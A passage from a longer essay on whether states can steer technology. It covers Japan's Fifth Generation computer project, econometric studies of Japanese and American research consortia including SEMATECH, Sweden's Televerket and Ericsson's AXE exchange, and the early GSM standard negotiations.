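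If a user asks whether someone can get from Tokyo to Kyoto, the computer finds no direct train, tries the second rule, and reaches Kyoto through Nagoya. If it first picks a line from Tokyo that leads nowhere, it goes back and tries another. Prolog, which dates from the early 1970s, is the best-known language that works this way. The two bets seemed to fit together because a search can be divided up. If five lines leave Tokyo, five processors can each follow one.

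In 1982, Prolog performed at best about 40,000 logical inferences per second, where an inference is one application of a rule. ICOT's main technical target was more than 100 million per second.

These choices looked reasonable at the time. American AI researchers also thought they needed specialised computers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (1997), and companies such as Symbolics were selling them profitably. Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist who had worked briefly at ICOT, argued ten years later that the planners had no real alternative to logic. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he judged that neural networks, on which today's AI models run, were still "a good seven years away".

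Treleaven also admired how the planners worked. They brought together leading Japanese experts and collected information from the best people abroad. They then built a consensus about the future, mostly among people who would not have to sell the computer, and distributed the resulting plan to industry.

### A plan the companies would not pay for

MITI expected the companies to contribute money, but they refused. According to Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, the budget therefore came to about 50 billion yen, half of what MITI had proposed, and the state paid all of it. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the final cost at 54 billion. Hitachi's president agreed to head the venture, and eight companies lent it researchers at public expense. Only Mitsubishi Electric, which got the contract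 to build the hardware, seemed enthusiastic.

Cusumano gives two reasons for the others' reluctance. The research was risky and had no immediate commercial use, and the way it was organised made it harder for companies to exploit. In most earlier projects, a small central staff drew up plans and contracted the work out to the companies, which could adapt it to their own products. ICOT did most of its research in common laboratories with strict common targets, so companies could not easily use the money for their own purposes. They stopped paying when they could not use the project to fund their own plans, which suggests that the ratification view is right about why companies usually like such projects.

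| | VLSI project | Fifth Generation project |
|---|---|---|
| Research phase | 1976–80 | 1982–93 |
| Total cost | about 70 billion yen | about 54 billion yen |
| Companies' money | about 40 billion yen | none |
| Companies lending researchers | five | eight |
| Researchers in the joint laboratory | about 100 | 50, rising to about 100 |
| Usual length of stay | four years | three years |
| Who picked the researchers | the laboratory's manager | mostly the companies |

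The factors in the last two rows affected the quality of the work. David Warren, a computer scientist at Bristol, thought ICOT's leaders were excellent but that it suffered because it could not choose its staff and lost most of them every three years. He pointed out in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that comparable institutes in Europe and America had neither handicap. A company has little reason to lend its best engineers to a project it doubts, even when the state pays for them.

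### How ordinary processors caught up

ICOT reached its speed target. By 1992 its parallel machines could perform more than 100 million inferences per second, about 2,500 times the 1982 figure. Warren compared this to climbing Everest or putting a man on the Moon, achievements that may bring no immediate economic benefit.

But everyone else's computers had improved as well. An example with invented figures shows why it is hard to keep specialised machines ahead. Suppose engineers design a machine to run logic programs ten times as fast as the best ordinary processor available when they start, and need four years to build it. If ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, they will be about six times faster by the time the machine is ready. It will then be only 1.6 times as fast as its rivals, and a year later they will have caught up. At that rate, ordinary processors will become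 about 100 times faster over a ten-year plan.

Makers of ordinary processors can also spread the cost of each new design over far more buyers. In the 1980s Apollo and then Sun Microsystems sold workstations built from standard parts that ran Unix, a standard operating system. These workstations were easier to program than specialised AI machines and much cheaper to maintain. By 1992, Warren wrote, new general-purpose processors equalled or beat the personal machines that ICOT had built to run Prolog. He thought commercial parallel computers might come close to ICOT's largest machines if someone moved ICOT's software onto them.

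The software had drifted from the original idea too. Prolog goes back to try other routes, which is awkward when many processors work at once, because one of them may already have passed its result to the others. Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist, addressed this problem while visiting ICOT by developing a language that uses "committed choice". *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that in such languages the computer follows the first rule whose conditions hold and ignores the rest. In the railway example, it would choose one suitable line out of Tokyo and never go back to try another.

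ICOT adopted a language of this kind, and it worked well for writing operating systems. But ICOT had given up part of logic programming to keep parallelism. The language no longer searched for answers by itself, which had been much of logic programming's appeal, and programmers had to say explicitly how to divide the work among processors. Warren thought this was too laborious for most users. He was something of a competitor, since his own group was developing a language that kept both abilities, but the loss he described was real.

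### Why the plan was hard to change

According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, researchers planned each of the project's three stages in detail only at the end of the one before. They replaced the programming language and dropped an early plan to develop new chips. But the project's length, its milestones and the promise to deliver special hardware stayed fixed, and Warren thought this ruled out the kind of reassessment that basic research needs.

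Callon (1995), in *Divided Sun*, explains why the hardware survived. The companies wanted to move the project's research towards Unix workstations once these began to win customers, but MITI's officials preferred to stay with the original plan. Taxpayers and the Ministry of Finance wanted "something in metal" for their money, and a specialised computer is easier to show them than software on a machine that anyone can buy. Futuristic research also avoided threatening American companies at a time when the United States was complaining about Japanese exports.

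The Fifth Generation project complicates the argument that consensus slows a government down. The companies wanted to change course and the state did not, so a government that acted only with their agreement would have moved sooner. MITI kept to its plan because of promises it had made to the rest of the government. The companies were not paying for the project, so they had little leverage over it. They also had little need to fight, because they could build workstations with their own money.

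An earlier MITI project is a better example of consensus causing the problem. In 1976 seventeen companies began developing tools for an automated "software factory". Cusumano reports that they wrote the tools for a programming language called PL/I, partly because it seemed more neutral than FORTRAN, which engineers used, or COBOL, which businesses used. PL/I never became generally popular. The companies also planned for programs that run in one go, just as programmers were starting to work interactively at a screen. They stuck to the early plans, and few people used the tools.

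MITI seems to have found it easier to start a new project than to correct an old one. In 1985, while ICOT was still developing special hardware, MITI launched Sigma, a project to spread Unix-based programming tools. Sigma relied on technology that many companies were already adopting on their own. Of these, 189 took part in some form, and nearly a dozen agreed to make the workstations. MITI was therefore backing both ordinary workstations and a replacement for them, which was a reasonable hedge whether or not anyone intended it.

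### Was the cooperation a show?

Callon interviewed about 100 Japanese researchers, managers and officials and studied four computer projects, including both of these. He concludes that the arrangements for cooperation were in many cases "a public show" that hid fierce conflict among the companies, among ministries, and between the companies and MITI. He reports that when engineers from NEC and Hitachi visited a Fujitsu laboratory for a supercomputer project, Fujitsu banned them from the bus to the railway station, in case they overheard its secrets, and told them to stay in their rooms except to use the toilet.

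Callon considers the VLSI project at most a partial success. He attributes that success to large subsidies that arrived when the companies were short of money and afraid of IBM. He doubts that anyone could repeat it, because by the 1980s the companies' most dangerous competitors were one another. Japanese officials were more hopeful. In *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, Fujimura (2009) describes how they launched an "armada" of similar projects when the chip industry slumped in the 1990s.

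The patent applications from the VLSI project allow a rough check on whether the companies' researchers worked together. Of these, 58% had a single inventor, 25% had several inventors from the same company, and 16% had inventors from different companies. So about two in five joint inventions involved rival firms. That is too many for the cooperation to have been merely for show, though the laboratory had excluded work close to a product. The companies also did not hide their quarrels from the project's managers. Outsiders, including American politicians who feared a united Japan, saw something closer to a show.

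The Fifth Generation project fits Callon's account differently. The companies had less to fight over because they had nothing to sell, and the main conflict was with the state. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that pooling companies' different strengths, the usual argument for joint research, probably mattered less than it had in the VLSI project. But they saw a benefit in borrowing researchers. Japanese engineers seldom changed employers, so a temporary institute was one of the few ways for them to work with people from elsewhere.

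MIT Technology Review's reviewer, who otherwise praised Callon, objected that he treated the failure of high-technology projects as the failure of Japanese industrial policy in general. The reviewer thought MITI had done well with declining industries, such as shipbuilding and textiles, and with simpler consumer electronics. Plans for those industries depend less on one technology. Callon's case is therefore strongest for the kind of technology that a government would most like to steer.

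### Whether selling computers was ever the aim

In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close", in a story that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Japan had spent $400 million without producing technology that its computer industry wanted, and MITI was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the project was meant to do basic research that would benefit the international community, never to make Japanese industry more competitive, and they conclude that it succeeded. Some evidence from the time supports them. In 1982 Shapiro wrote that the project aimed to do original research, share its results with the world, and refute the accusation that Japan only exploited other people's knowledge. Giving away the software was consistent with these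 aims.

But Shapiro's report also described the goal as complete systems suitable for the main computer applications of the following decade, and *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* gives the purpose as boosting Japan's computer industry. MITI had asked the companies to help pay, so it presumably expected them to gain something. The project probably had both aims at the start, and the commercial one became less prominent as it became less likely to be achieved.

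Odagiri and colleagues conclude that the project's most important achievement was the spillover of knowledge to people who had not paid for the research. Such spillover is a good reason for a state to fund research, since companies will spend too little on knowledge they cannot keep to themselves. It also helps to explain why these companies would not pay. Odagiri and colleagues still doubted that the project could be a model for others.

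We should read the contemporary praise with some care. ICOT's own research director chaired its evaluation workshop in June 1992, according to ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992). The ten speakers were foreign scientists, many of whom had cooperated with the project. Shapiro (1992), one of the speakers, compared the event to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" by a "Logic Programming Mafia" against the two MITI officials present, who had to decide whether ICOT would continue. He noted that, as far as he knew, the speakers had not coordinated, and that they might simply be right.

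Their criticisms are more informative, because they had good reason to be kind. Most thought the hardware would matter less in the long run than the software, and some called the hardware investment a mistake. Shapiro concluded that ICOT had shown its approach to be practical but not superior. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel, in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), put the economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", though he expected it to eventually be large.

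The project had a clearer effect on other governments. Warren credits the perceived Japanese threat with stimulating Britain's Alvey research programme and an American consortium in Texas. The US Defense Department also started a $600 million computing programme partly inspired by the Japanese project. Treleaven says the European Commission set up ESPRIT in response, but the dates do not fit well. Davignon had been meeting the heads of Europe's electronics firms since early 1980, and Japan did not announce its plan until October 1981 (Warren, 1982, *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*). The announcement may well have helped persuade European ministers to fund ESPRIT.

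### What the companies built

Treleaven says that the launch of the Fifth Generation project spurred Japanese companies to move major resources into software, and that they overtook the Europeans during the 1980s. That would count as steering, and he had watched the industry closely, but he gives no figures and the timing again weakens his claim. Cusumano found that Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Fujitsu had all set up software factories between the late 1960s and the late 1970s. The project may have added to their interest in artificial intelligence, but they were already investing in software.

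The project's technology reached few products. Fujitsu developed a tool that used Prolog to find reusable pieces of software, and some other companies released Prolog tools, though the market for them was unclear. Many Japanese laboratories had one of the personal machines that Mitsubishi Electric built for ICOT, but hardly anyone outside the project seemed to use them. In their own laboratories, the companies kept working on approaches that ICOT had left aside, including neural networks and the rival programming language LISP. But the New York Times story credited the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science, and they returned to employers who could use that training however they liked.

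Both the companies and the officials were wrong about the larger question of where computing was heading. NIRA, a Japanese think tank, notes that the big manufacturers followed IBM into mainframe computers with the government's encouragement, and that manufacturers and government alike then misjudged the rise of the personal computer.

The companies did back one plan that came from a professor. In 1984 Ken Sakamura of the University of Tokyo started TRON, a private project to design a new family of processors and operating systems. By 1988 scores of companies had joined, and Japanese firms were selling TRON chips. Callon says that MITI deliberately stayed in the background, because TRON was meant to weaken the hold of Microsoft and Intel on personal computers and an official project would have angered the Americans. Users had so much invested in existing machines that TRON faced a difficult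 market, but the companies spent their own money on it because they could imagine selling the result.

In both MITI projects, the state influenced research more than products. It got five rivals to share a laboratory that none of them had wanted, and it kept about 100 researchers working for a decade on a kind of computer their employers would not have funded. The state did steer research in both cases, and the second is stronger evidence of this than anything in ESPRIT. But the VLSI companies went on to make the chips they had already planned, probably sooner and with more Japanese equipment, and the Fifth Generation companies kept making conventional computers. Samuels found a similar division in Japanese energy, where the state had jurisdiction and the firms kept control. In the Fifth Generation project, the state also had to pay the full cost of the research, which made it more like a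 customer than a party to a bargain.

The state eventually moved towards the companies' approach. From April 1993 ICOT ran a two-year follow-on project to combine its technology with existing computers, as Warren and Shapiro had urged. Much of the work was moving the software from the special machines to ordinary ones running Unix, about a decade after the first Unix workstations had gone on sale.

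## Would firms have done it anyway? Measured effects of research consortia

How an industry fares after a programme can make the programme look better or worse than it was. Britain's Alvey programme, which paid firms and universities for joint computing research from 1983 to 1988 in response to the Fifth Generation project, met many of its technical targets. *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray 1993) draws on the programme's final evaluation, which Ray helped to write. The evaluators found that Alvey had built lasting networks among British researchers and new links between companies and universities. But British firms lost market share while the programme ran, and some of the largest passed wholly or partly into foreign ownership, which the evaluators called the major disappointment.

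British firms might have lost as much ground without Alvey, or even more. Economists who have compared members of Japanese and American research consortia with similar firms outside them usually find that the members did slightly better.

### Counting patents

The largest body of evidence comes from Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara (not the Sakakibara who studied the VLSI project). They asked each Japanese ministry for records of the joint company research it had sponsored and compiled a nearly complete list of consortia formed from 1980 to 1992. About 145 had enough data to analyse. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office then matched each consortium's stated goals to classes of patent. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) used these matches to count patents in the targeted fields before, during and after each project, both for each member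 and for comparable firms that had not joined.

In an invented example of the comparison, a member files 100 patents a year in a field before a consortium starts and 126 afterwards, while a similar outsider goes from 50 to 60, a rise of 20%. At that growth rate, the member would have reached 120, so the comparison credits the consortium with the other 6 patents, a gain of 5%. The estimate excludes the member's larger size and the growth both firms shared.

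In the comparison closest to this design, members gained about 5% over outsiders. That figure uses patents that Japanese firms took out in the United States, which they tended to reserve for their most promising ideas because of the extra trouble and expense. A looser comparison gave much larger gains, but some of its results look implausible. Members were already patenting about 63% more than outsiders in the year a consortium began, even after an adjustment for earlier patents. Joint research could hardly have produced that lead within months. More likely, ministries recruited firms whose patenting was already speeding up.

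The timing of the patents also suggests that firms were protecting their own interests. Members' lead over outsiders shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when about half of the consortia ended, and then grew again. In many of these projects, the government assigned patents from the joint research to the consortium instead of the companies. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies held back useful discoveries until the project ended and they could file the patents themselves. The companies may also have needed a few more years to build on what they had learned.

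In interviews, firms also said that when they thought a consortium's technology would sell, they often ran a parallel research programme of their own. Branstetter and Sakakibara could not measure this spending, so some of the gain they attribute to cooperation may have come from the extra money. Firms were putting their own money into the field they had agreed on with the state, but we cannot tell from the interviews whether they would have done so without the consortium.

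### Did members spend more?

In an earlier study of firms' research as a whole, *Japanese Research Consortia*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997) reported that frequent participants spent more on research and got more out of it. Sakakibara and Dodgson (2003) reported in *Strategic Research Partnerships* that joining one more project a year raised a firm's patents per unit of research spending by 4 to 8%.

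The effect on spending is less certain than the effect on patents. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998) published supplementary tables with the final version, including estimates for 1983 to 1989 that adjust for general year-to-year trends. The table below gives the estimated effect of one more consortium, with a 95% margin of error in brackets.

| Effect on | Using differences between firms as well | Comparing each firm only with itself |
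|---|---|---|
| Total research spending | +1.4% (±1.2) | +0.1% (±1.4) |
| Patents for a given level of spending | +2.9% (±2.0) | +2.3% (±2.4) |

Firms that belonged to many consortia spent more on research than other firms. But when a firm joined another consortium, its research spending hardly changed, while its patenting probably rose a little. If the spending that firms reported included the subsidy, a flat total means that public money displaced some of their own. If it did not, they maintained their own spending and the subsidy added to it. The subsidies were also probably small beside the budgets of companies the size of Hitachi or NEC, so an increase might not show up in the data.

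American results are similar. The Advanced Technology Program, a US government agency that funded early-stage commercial research, commissioned a study of its own consortia, *Measuring the Impact of ATP-Funded Research Consortia on Research Productivity*. Sakakibara and Branstetter (2002) compared 65 participating firms with 184 others and found that taking part in one more consortium was associated with nearly 8% more patents that year. They thought this was probably an underestimate because their data ended in 1995, before most of the projects had finished.

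### A firm that was already going there

Participants in the American study averaged $437 million a year in research spending and 132 patents, compared with $106 million and 38 patents for the outsiders. Comparing each firm with its own past removes such differences, as long as they stay constant.

The comparison cannot account for a change in a company's plans. Suppose a company decides in 1985 to move into optical chips, joins a government consortium on them in 1986, and patents more in that field in 1987. A rival with no interest in optical chips stays out, and its patents do not rise. The comparison attributes the whole difference to the consortium, although the company would have done the research anyway.

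Only random selection would fully solve the problem, and Sakakibara and Branstetter acknowledge that without it they cannot easily prove that the consortia caused the gains. Officials have good reason to avoid a lottery, since they want the strongest firms in their projects. Outsiders' patents in the targeted fields also rose after consortia began, perhaps because ministries chose fields that were already popular. The Japanese study subtracts that rise to correct partly for this. But if outsiders also learned from the consortia, subtracting their gains makes the consortia look less useful than they were.

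Patent counts are also weak evidence about the direction of research. A 5% rise in patents in a consortium's targeted fields does not show whether the ministry or the firms proposed those fields, or which designs the firms pursued within them. Firms also cannot patent everything they gain, including much of what their researchers learn from one another.

### Similar firms and basic research

Branstetter and Sakakibara could say more about which consortia did well, because the same firms took part in several of them. They compared members' patent portfolios to score how similar their technologies were, from 0 to 1. The average consortium scored 0.47. Patenting rose more when members were more similar and had more to learn from each other's work. In one estimate, a consortium that scored 0.2 higher than another had roughly 14% more growth in its members' patents. This result held in their strictest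 test.

Competition between members seemed to have the opposite effect. Firms that sell the same products may fear that joint research will lower everyone's costs and then prices, leaving them no better off. Members who met more often in the same markets tended to gain less, but the effect was too uncertain to pass the strictest test, and it reversed in a smaller sample.

Consortia that did basic research did better than those closer to products. This evidence is weaker because it comes from 53 consortia whose participating managers rated how basic the research was on a five-point scale. A rating one point higher went with about 80% more growth in patents. That is so much larger than the average gain from joining a consortium that the projects probably differed in other ways too. Still, the direction of the result fits the experience of the VLSI project and ESPRIT, where firms shared early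 research fairly willingly and kept product work to themselves.

A consortium's budget made little difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara take this to mean that design matters more than money, although they acknowledge that their spending data may be too rough to show an effect.

Sakakibara and Dodgson describe a survey with 398 responses from senior research managers at companies that had joined Japanese research consortia. The managers mentioned gains in researcher training and awareness of research, rather than products, and did not think the consortia were critical to their competitive position.

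Similarity between members affected spending too. Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, followed 267 Japanese firms for 13 years. Firms that joined consortia with technically diverse members spent more on research, while those in consortia of similar firms were more likely to cut back. Her explanation is that a firm has to do its own research before it can use unfamiliar knowledge. A camera maker must hire chemists before it can learn from a chemical company, whereas two chip makers already understand each other's work and can divide it, so each does less.

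### Fourteen chip makers and a smaller bill

The best-known consortium of similar firms is SEMATECH. Fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed it in 1987 and 1988 to improve how they made chips, after Japanese producers had taken much of their market. The consortium spent about $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid nearly half. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, up to $15 million each, and could still do any research they liked on their own.

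Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked what happened to members' total research spending, including their contributions to SEMATECH. They gave two possible reasons for forming a consortium, which predict different results. Firms may join to commit one another to research that benefits the whole industry, which each would otherwise leave to its rivals. Spending should then rise, and a subsidy makes sense because firms would be tempted to drop out. Or firms may join so that fourteen members don't each pay for the same experiment. Spending should then fall, and they need no subsidy because sharing already saves them money.

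Their arithmetic shows how strong the second effect could be. Each of fourteen equal members puts in $1 and the government matches the total, so SEMATECH does $28 of research. Suppose each dollar of that is worth 10 cents of a member's own research. The member gets the equivalent of $2.80, so it can cut its own programme by that amount and still know as much as before. After its $1 contribution, it saves $1.80. On these assumptions, members' total spending falls whenever a dollar of SEMATECH research is worth more than about 4 cents to each of them.

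Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales between SEMATECH members and non-members, using accounts from 1970 to 1993 for 71 American chip firms. They estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut total research spending by about $300 million a year. They also polled all fourteen current and former members. Of the five that replied, three said SEMATECH had not changed their research budgets and two said it had let them spend less.

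Members' research spending fell by about three times the public subsidy, which would count as a failure if the government measured success by private research spending. If public money had only replaced private money, the fall should have been no more than about $100 million. Less duplication could explain the rest, but so could members simply doing less research. Irwin and Klenow tried to settle this by looking at members' productivity, investment and profits, but those results were much less informative.

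The estimate is open to question. It includes only six of the fourteen members because the data covered only companies whose main business was chips, which excluded IBM and AT&T. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), describe the effect as small and only marginally significant. They also argue that sharing research does not have to reduce spending, because it can make a company's own projects worthwhile.

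Sharing costs can increase total research spending. Suppose two companies could each develop a new chip worth 70, but each would have to spend 60 on preliminary research and then 20 on its own design. Each would lose 10, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary research, each spends 30 on it and 20 on design, and makes a profit of 20. Total research spending rises from zero to 100. Irwin and Klenow had assumed that SEMATECH's research substituted for its members' own. Flamm and Wang reply that nobody had shown this, and add that savings could attract new firms, whose research would offset some of the cuts.

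SEMATECH's funding after the subsidy ended gives Irwin and Klenow some support. Public money stopped in 1996 by mutual agreement, and members went on to contribute more than they had before, so by then they evidently thought the consortium worth funding on their own. That doesn't prove they would have started it alone in 1987, when it had no track record and firms had to trust rivals with their research plans. Congress had relaxed competition law for joint research only three years earlier.

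SEMATECH changed course by shifting its spending toward the makers of chip-making equipment. By 1991 it was putting about $130 million of its $233 million budget into projects with them, up from under $30 million two years before. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had stopped developing advanced processes and had begun handing cash to equipment companies. Executives of other members said their companies had started to buy more American equipment because of the shift. Equipment suppliers probably gained from Japan's VLSI project too.

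### Robots, and whether the state is needed

If firms can share research profitably, they might do so without a ministry. Lechevalier, Ikeda and Nishimura (2008) tested this with Japanese robot research in *The Effect of Participation in Government Consortia on the R&D Productivity*. They identified which of 13,711 robot patents, filed by 316 companies between 1991 and 2004, came out of twelve government consortia. They counted the claims in each patent, which define what it protects, rather than the patents themselves. A patent with more claims usually covers a broader invention.

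Each additional consortium in a firm's past was associated with about 2.3% more claims. Among firms that had taken part in at least one consortium, the figure was 13%. Private collaboration between companies, which the researchers identified from patents with inventors at different organisations, was associated with more claims in the same year but had no lasting effect, whereas experience of government projects did.

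Lechevalier and colleagues offer several reasons why the state might add to what firms do on their own. Government projects took on riskier subjects and usually had more participants. The parties agreed at the start who would own the results, and outside committees monitored the work. Most of the companies they interviewed said that firms collaborated less than they should, partly because bargaining over the results was troublesome, and one company said collaboration was easier when the government or a large firm took the lead. This supports the argument that a state can help rivals cooperate, although a large public project and a joint patent by two companies are only loosely comparable.

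The effect appeared only from about 1998. Before then, the industry ministry had paid for unrelated projects, such as robots for hazardous places. In 1998 it began a project to develop humanoid robots as part of a strategy for the whole industry, and later programmes also included users of robots, such as security companies. The humanoid project met some of its technical goals but led to no commercial product. The timing suggests that a clearer plan helped, but the later period covers only a few years, and other conditions could have changed.

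Selection is a problem here too, since participants averaged 152 robot patents each and other firms 29. The researchers tried to correct for this by using a firm's participation three to five years earlier to predict its current participation. The effect remained, but it disappeared when they used participation six to eight years earlier. Some companies also stayed away, probably because they did not want to disclose what they knew. Toyota and Sony joined none of the 17 programmes commissioned between 1991 and 2005, while Hitachi and Toshiba joined seven each.

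This study also has some evidence on technical direction. Patents that came directly from the consortia were more likely than others to concern mobile robots, artificial intelligence, image processing and sound recognition, the frontier fields that officials wanted to develop. But there were only 94 such patents, less than 1% of the total. Lechevalier and colleagues also compared all the patents of participating and non-participating firms, and found much the same mix of fields in both groups. This suggests that the projects did not draw much of the participants' own research towards the frontier, unless participants had started out behind the other firms in those fields.

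## What the state brings to the table: Swedish telephone exchanges, GSM and Dutch energy

In most research consortia the state offered firms money, usually not much compared with what they already spent. State telephone companies had more to bargain with. They bought most of the telephone equipment in their countries, wrote its specifications and could buy elsewhere. If bargaining lets the state steer a technology when it has something firms need, it should have worked there, and less well in Dutch energy policy after 2001, where the government asked established companies to help plan their own replacement.

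### A customer that could build its own

For most of the twentieth century, Sweden's one large buyer of telephone exchanges, the machines that connect one line to another, was the state telephone company, Televerket, and its one large maker was Ericsson. The historian Mats Fridlund (2000), in *Switching Relations and Trajectories*, treats their computer-controlled exchange, AXE, as a case of public technology procurement, in which a public body orders something that does not exist yet. He uses the term "development pair" for a state agency and a firm that develop technology together over decades. Ericsson's published company history, to which he contributed, names similar partnerships in Swedish power, railways and defence.

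Televerket had its own engineers and factories, and people moved between it and Ericsson. The engineer Helge Ericsson became Televerket's director-general and then, in 1942, chief executive of the Ericsson company. A Televerket manager also proposed the type of automatic exchange that Ericsson introduced in 1923. Ericsson was doing well with manual exchanges and was the last of the large makers to offer an automatic one, according to *I Nationens tjänst* (Ioannidis 1998), a Swedish study of Televerket's strategy.

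Close contact did not always change Ericsson's plans, though. In 1956 Bertil Bjurel of Televerket persuaded the company to join a board that would coordinate research on electronics. Ericsson was unenthusiastic, he recalled, "but when your largest customer speaks, you listen and accept." Ericsson's *Joint development in electronics* reports that the board achieved very little. By the late 1960s Ericsson and Televerket were designing rival computer-controlled exchanges, and both projects were late and over budget.

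Bjurel, by then director-general, had several times proposed a joint development company. By his account, which Ericsson's *Ellemtel and the axe* draws on, Ericsson's chairman, Marcus Wallenberg, approved the idea at a lunch on 2 September 1969. That month Australia's telephone authority, a loyal customer, chose an exchange from the American company ITT over Ericsson's AKE. Many Ericsson managers still disliked the plan, and the technical deputy chief executive commissioned a memo on why the company should not share its most important project with a customer.

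The joint company, Ellemtel, began work in July 1970, owned equally by Ericsson and Televerket. Ericsson got the sole right to sell Ellemtel's products abroad, and Televerket's factories could make them for the Swedish market. More than half of the first staff came from Televerket. Ericsson's *Development of the AXE system* explains that Televerket needed an exchange suited to the Swedish network, while Ericsson needed one that it could sell in as many countries as possible. Ellemtel's engineers met both needs by building AXE from modules that a customer could combine in different ways.

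Ericsson had meanwhile kept working on AKE, so this case, unlike ESPRIT, includes a record of what the firm would otherwise have done. Ericsson's *From AKE to AXE*, by Fridlund, describes a 1971 proposal for a version of AKE for local exchanges. It used existing technology, and its supporters estimated that it would cost less than AXE, which needed its own microprocessor at an extra cost of 100 million kronor. Televerket backed AXE, and after much internal conflict Ericsson's management abandoned the AKE proposal in May 1972. It then put nearly its whole research budget into Ellemtel. The project cost about 500 million kronor, of which Ericsson paid about three-quarters (Ioannidis puts its share at 65%).

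Ericsson thus moved its own money from one design to another rather than just taking on extra work. It is harder to say how much Televerket caused this. AKE had serious weaknesses. By the late 1960s it was uneconomic for local exchanges with more than 10,000 subscribers, Fridlund writes in *AKE an electronic dead end*, and the Australian defeat had made it harder to sell. Ericsson might have dropped it within a few years anyway. But in 1972 the company was divided, and Televerket, its largest domestic customer and half-owner of the joint company, took one side. Much of this account comes from Ericsson's own history and the memoirs of Bjurel, who had reason to remember the joint company as a good idea.

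A later dispute is easier to judge because we know what Ericsson proposed, how the state agency Televerket responded and what Ericsson then did. In the 1970s the Nordic telephone companies designed a shared mobile telephone system, NMT, which needed special exchanges. Ericsson wanted to supply the old AKE and was reluctant to adapt AXE. According to Manninen's *Elaboration of NMT and GSM Standards* (2002), Televerket replied that it would then buy from another manufacturer. The likely alternative was the Japanese company NEC, which made AXE's strongest competitor. Ericsson adapted AXE, and by 1992 it had orders for nearly 400 AXE mobile exchanges, about 40% of the world market. Ericsson's radio subsidiary had also been pushing it into mobile telephony, so Televerket was not the only influence, but the sequence of events suggests that its threat mattered.

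Televerket's threat worked because NEC was an alternative supplier. In the early 1980s Ericsson supplied all the exchanges for the Nordic mobile networks, and Finland's state operator came to think that Ericsson no longer tried to meet its requirements. The Finns were pleased when Nokia developed a competing exchange. A state that helps one national firm become strong can therefore lose its ability to refuse that firm.

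The state also used its orders for purposes that had little to do with technology. In the recession of 1976–77, Ericsson planned to close a Swedish factory. The government intervened, and Televerket ordered 240,000 lines of AXE on condition that Ericsson did not cut production in Sweden. The order changed Ericsson's plans for its factories and gave AXE a large domestic sale just as the firm was trying to sell it abroad.

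A public customer does not guarantee a good product. Britain's state telephone operator also developed a digital exchange, System X, with domestic firms, but it sold poorly abroad. In *The Development of Public Switching Systems in the UK and Sweden*, Molina compares the two countries' systems and looks for the reasons for their different results in the design of the technology, the institutions around it and the strategies for spreading it. Ericsson had depended on exports for decades, so it had a reason to resist a design that suited only its home customer.

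### Thirteen countries to two

Mobile telephony was a harder problem because no single state controlled the European market. In 1982 the Netherlands and the Nordic countries proposed a common system to the European association of postal and telephone authorities. The association set up a committee, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, which gave GSM its name. Philippe Dupuis, who led the French delegation, recalls in *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (2007) that most members were state monopolies that also regulated telephones and protected their national manufacturers.

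Governments had good reason to expect failure. France and Britain tried to agree on a joint mobile system in 1982, but each then chose its own, as Ericsson's *End of Franco-British cooperation* describes. In 1983 France and Germany planned a shared analogue system, partly because their manufacturers wanted to keep out foreign standards. The two countries judged the proposals inadequate and cancelled it the next year. In 1985 Britain, France, Germany and Italy all launched analogue networks, and a phone made for one did not work on the others.

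France and Germany then joined the effort to build a digital system. According to Ericsson's *Power politics*, they subsidised four digital radio projects, two in each country. They would share the results with the committee, but their more or less explicit aim was to give French and German firms a lead when orders came.

By early 1987, after tests in Paris, the committee had two candidates. The narrowband design used channels 200 kilohertz wide, each shared by eight calls that took turns transmitting. The wideband design, which the French company Alcatel promoted and its German subsidiary had developed, used much wider channels. Ericsson's *Wideband versus narrowband* gives the operators' objections to the wideband design. In many countries, older analogue networks left at most 15 megahertz in each direction for the new system. Wideband needed blocks of at least 5 megahertz, so only three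 would fit. The same spectrum would hold 75 narrowband channels, so an operator could move customers from the old network a little at a time. The operators also objected that wideband cost too much in thinly populated areas, which mattered greatly to the Nordic countries, and that Alcatel owned a significant part of the technology.

When the committee met in Madeira in February 1987, only France and Germany favoured wideband. Haug (2007), who chaired the committee, gives the count as 13 to 2 in *The Road To GSM*, and adds that French and German engineers also preferred narrowband but their superiors did not. The committee needed unanimity, so the two countries could block narrowband. Stephen Temple, a British official, suggested adopting it as a "working assumption", which let the engineers carry on with the detailed work without anyone having to concede defeat.

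The opposition then collapsed within three months. Siemens, Alcatel's competitor in Germany, had secretly agreed to cooperate with Ericsson and brought Ericsson's engineers to a two-day hearing before the German telephone authority, according to Ericsson's *Diplomacy required*. Germany switched to narrowband on 17 March. French officials held several meetings with Alcatel, whose head of mobile technology went to a seminar in Brussels in April and found that everyone else supported narrowband. On 19 May ministers or officials from France, Germany, Italy and Britain signed a declaration in Bonn supporting the narrowband system.

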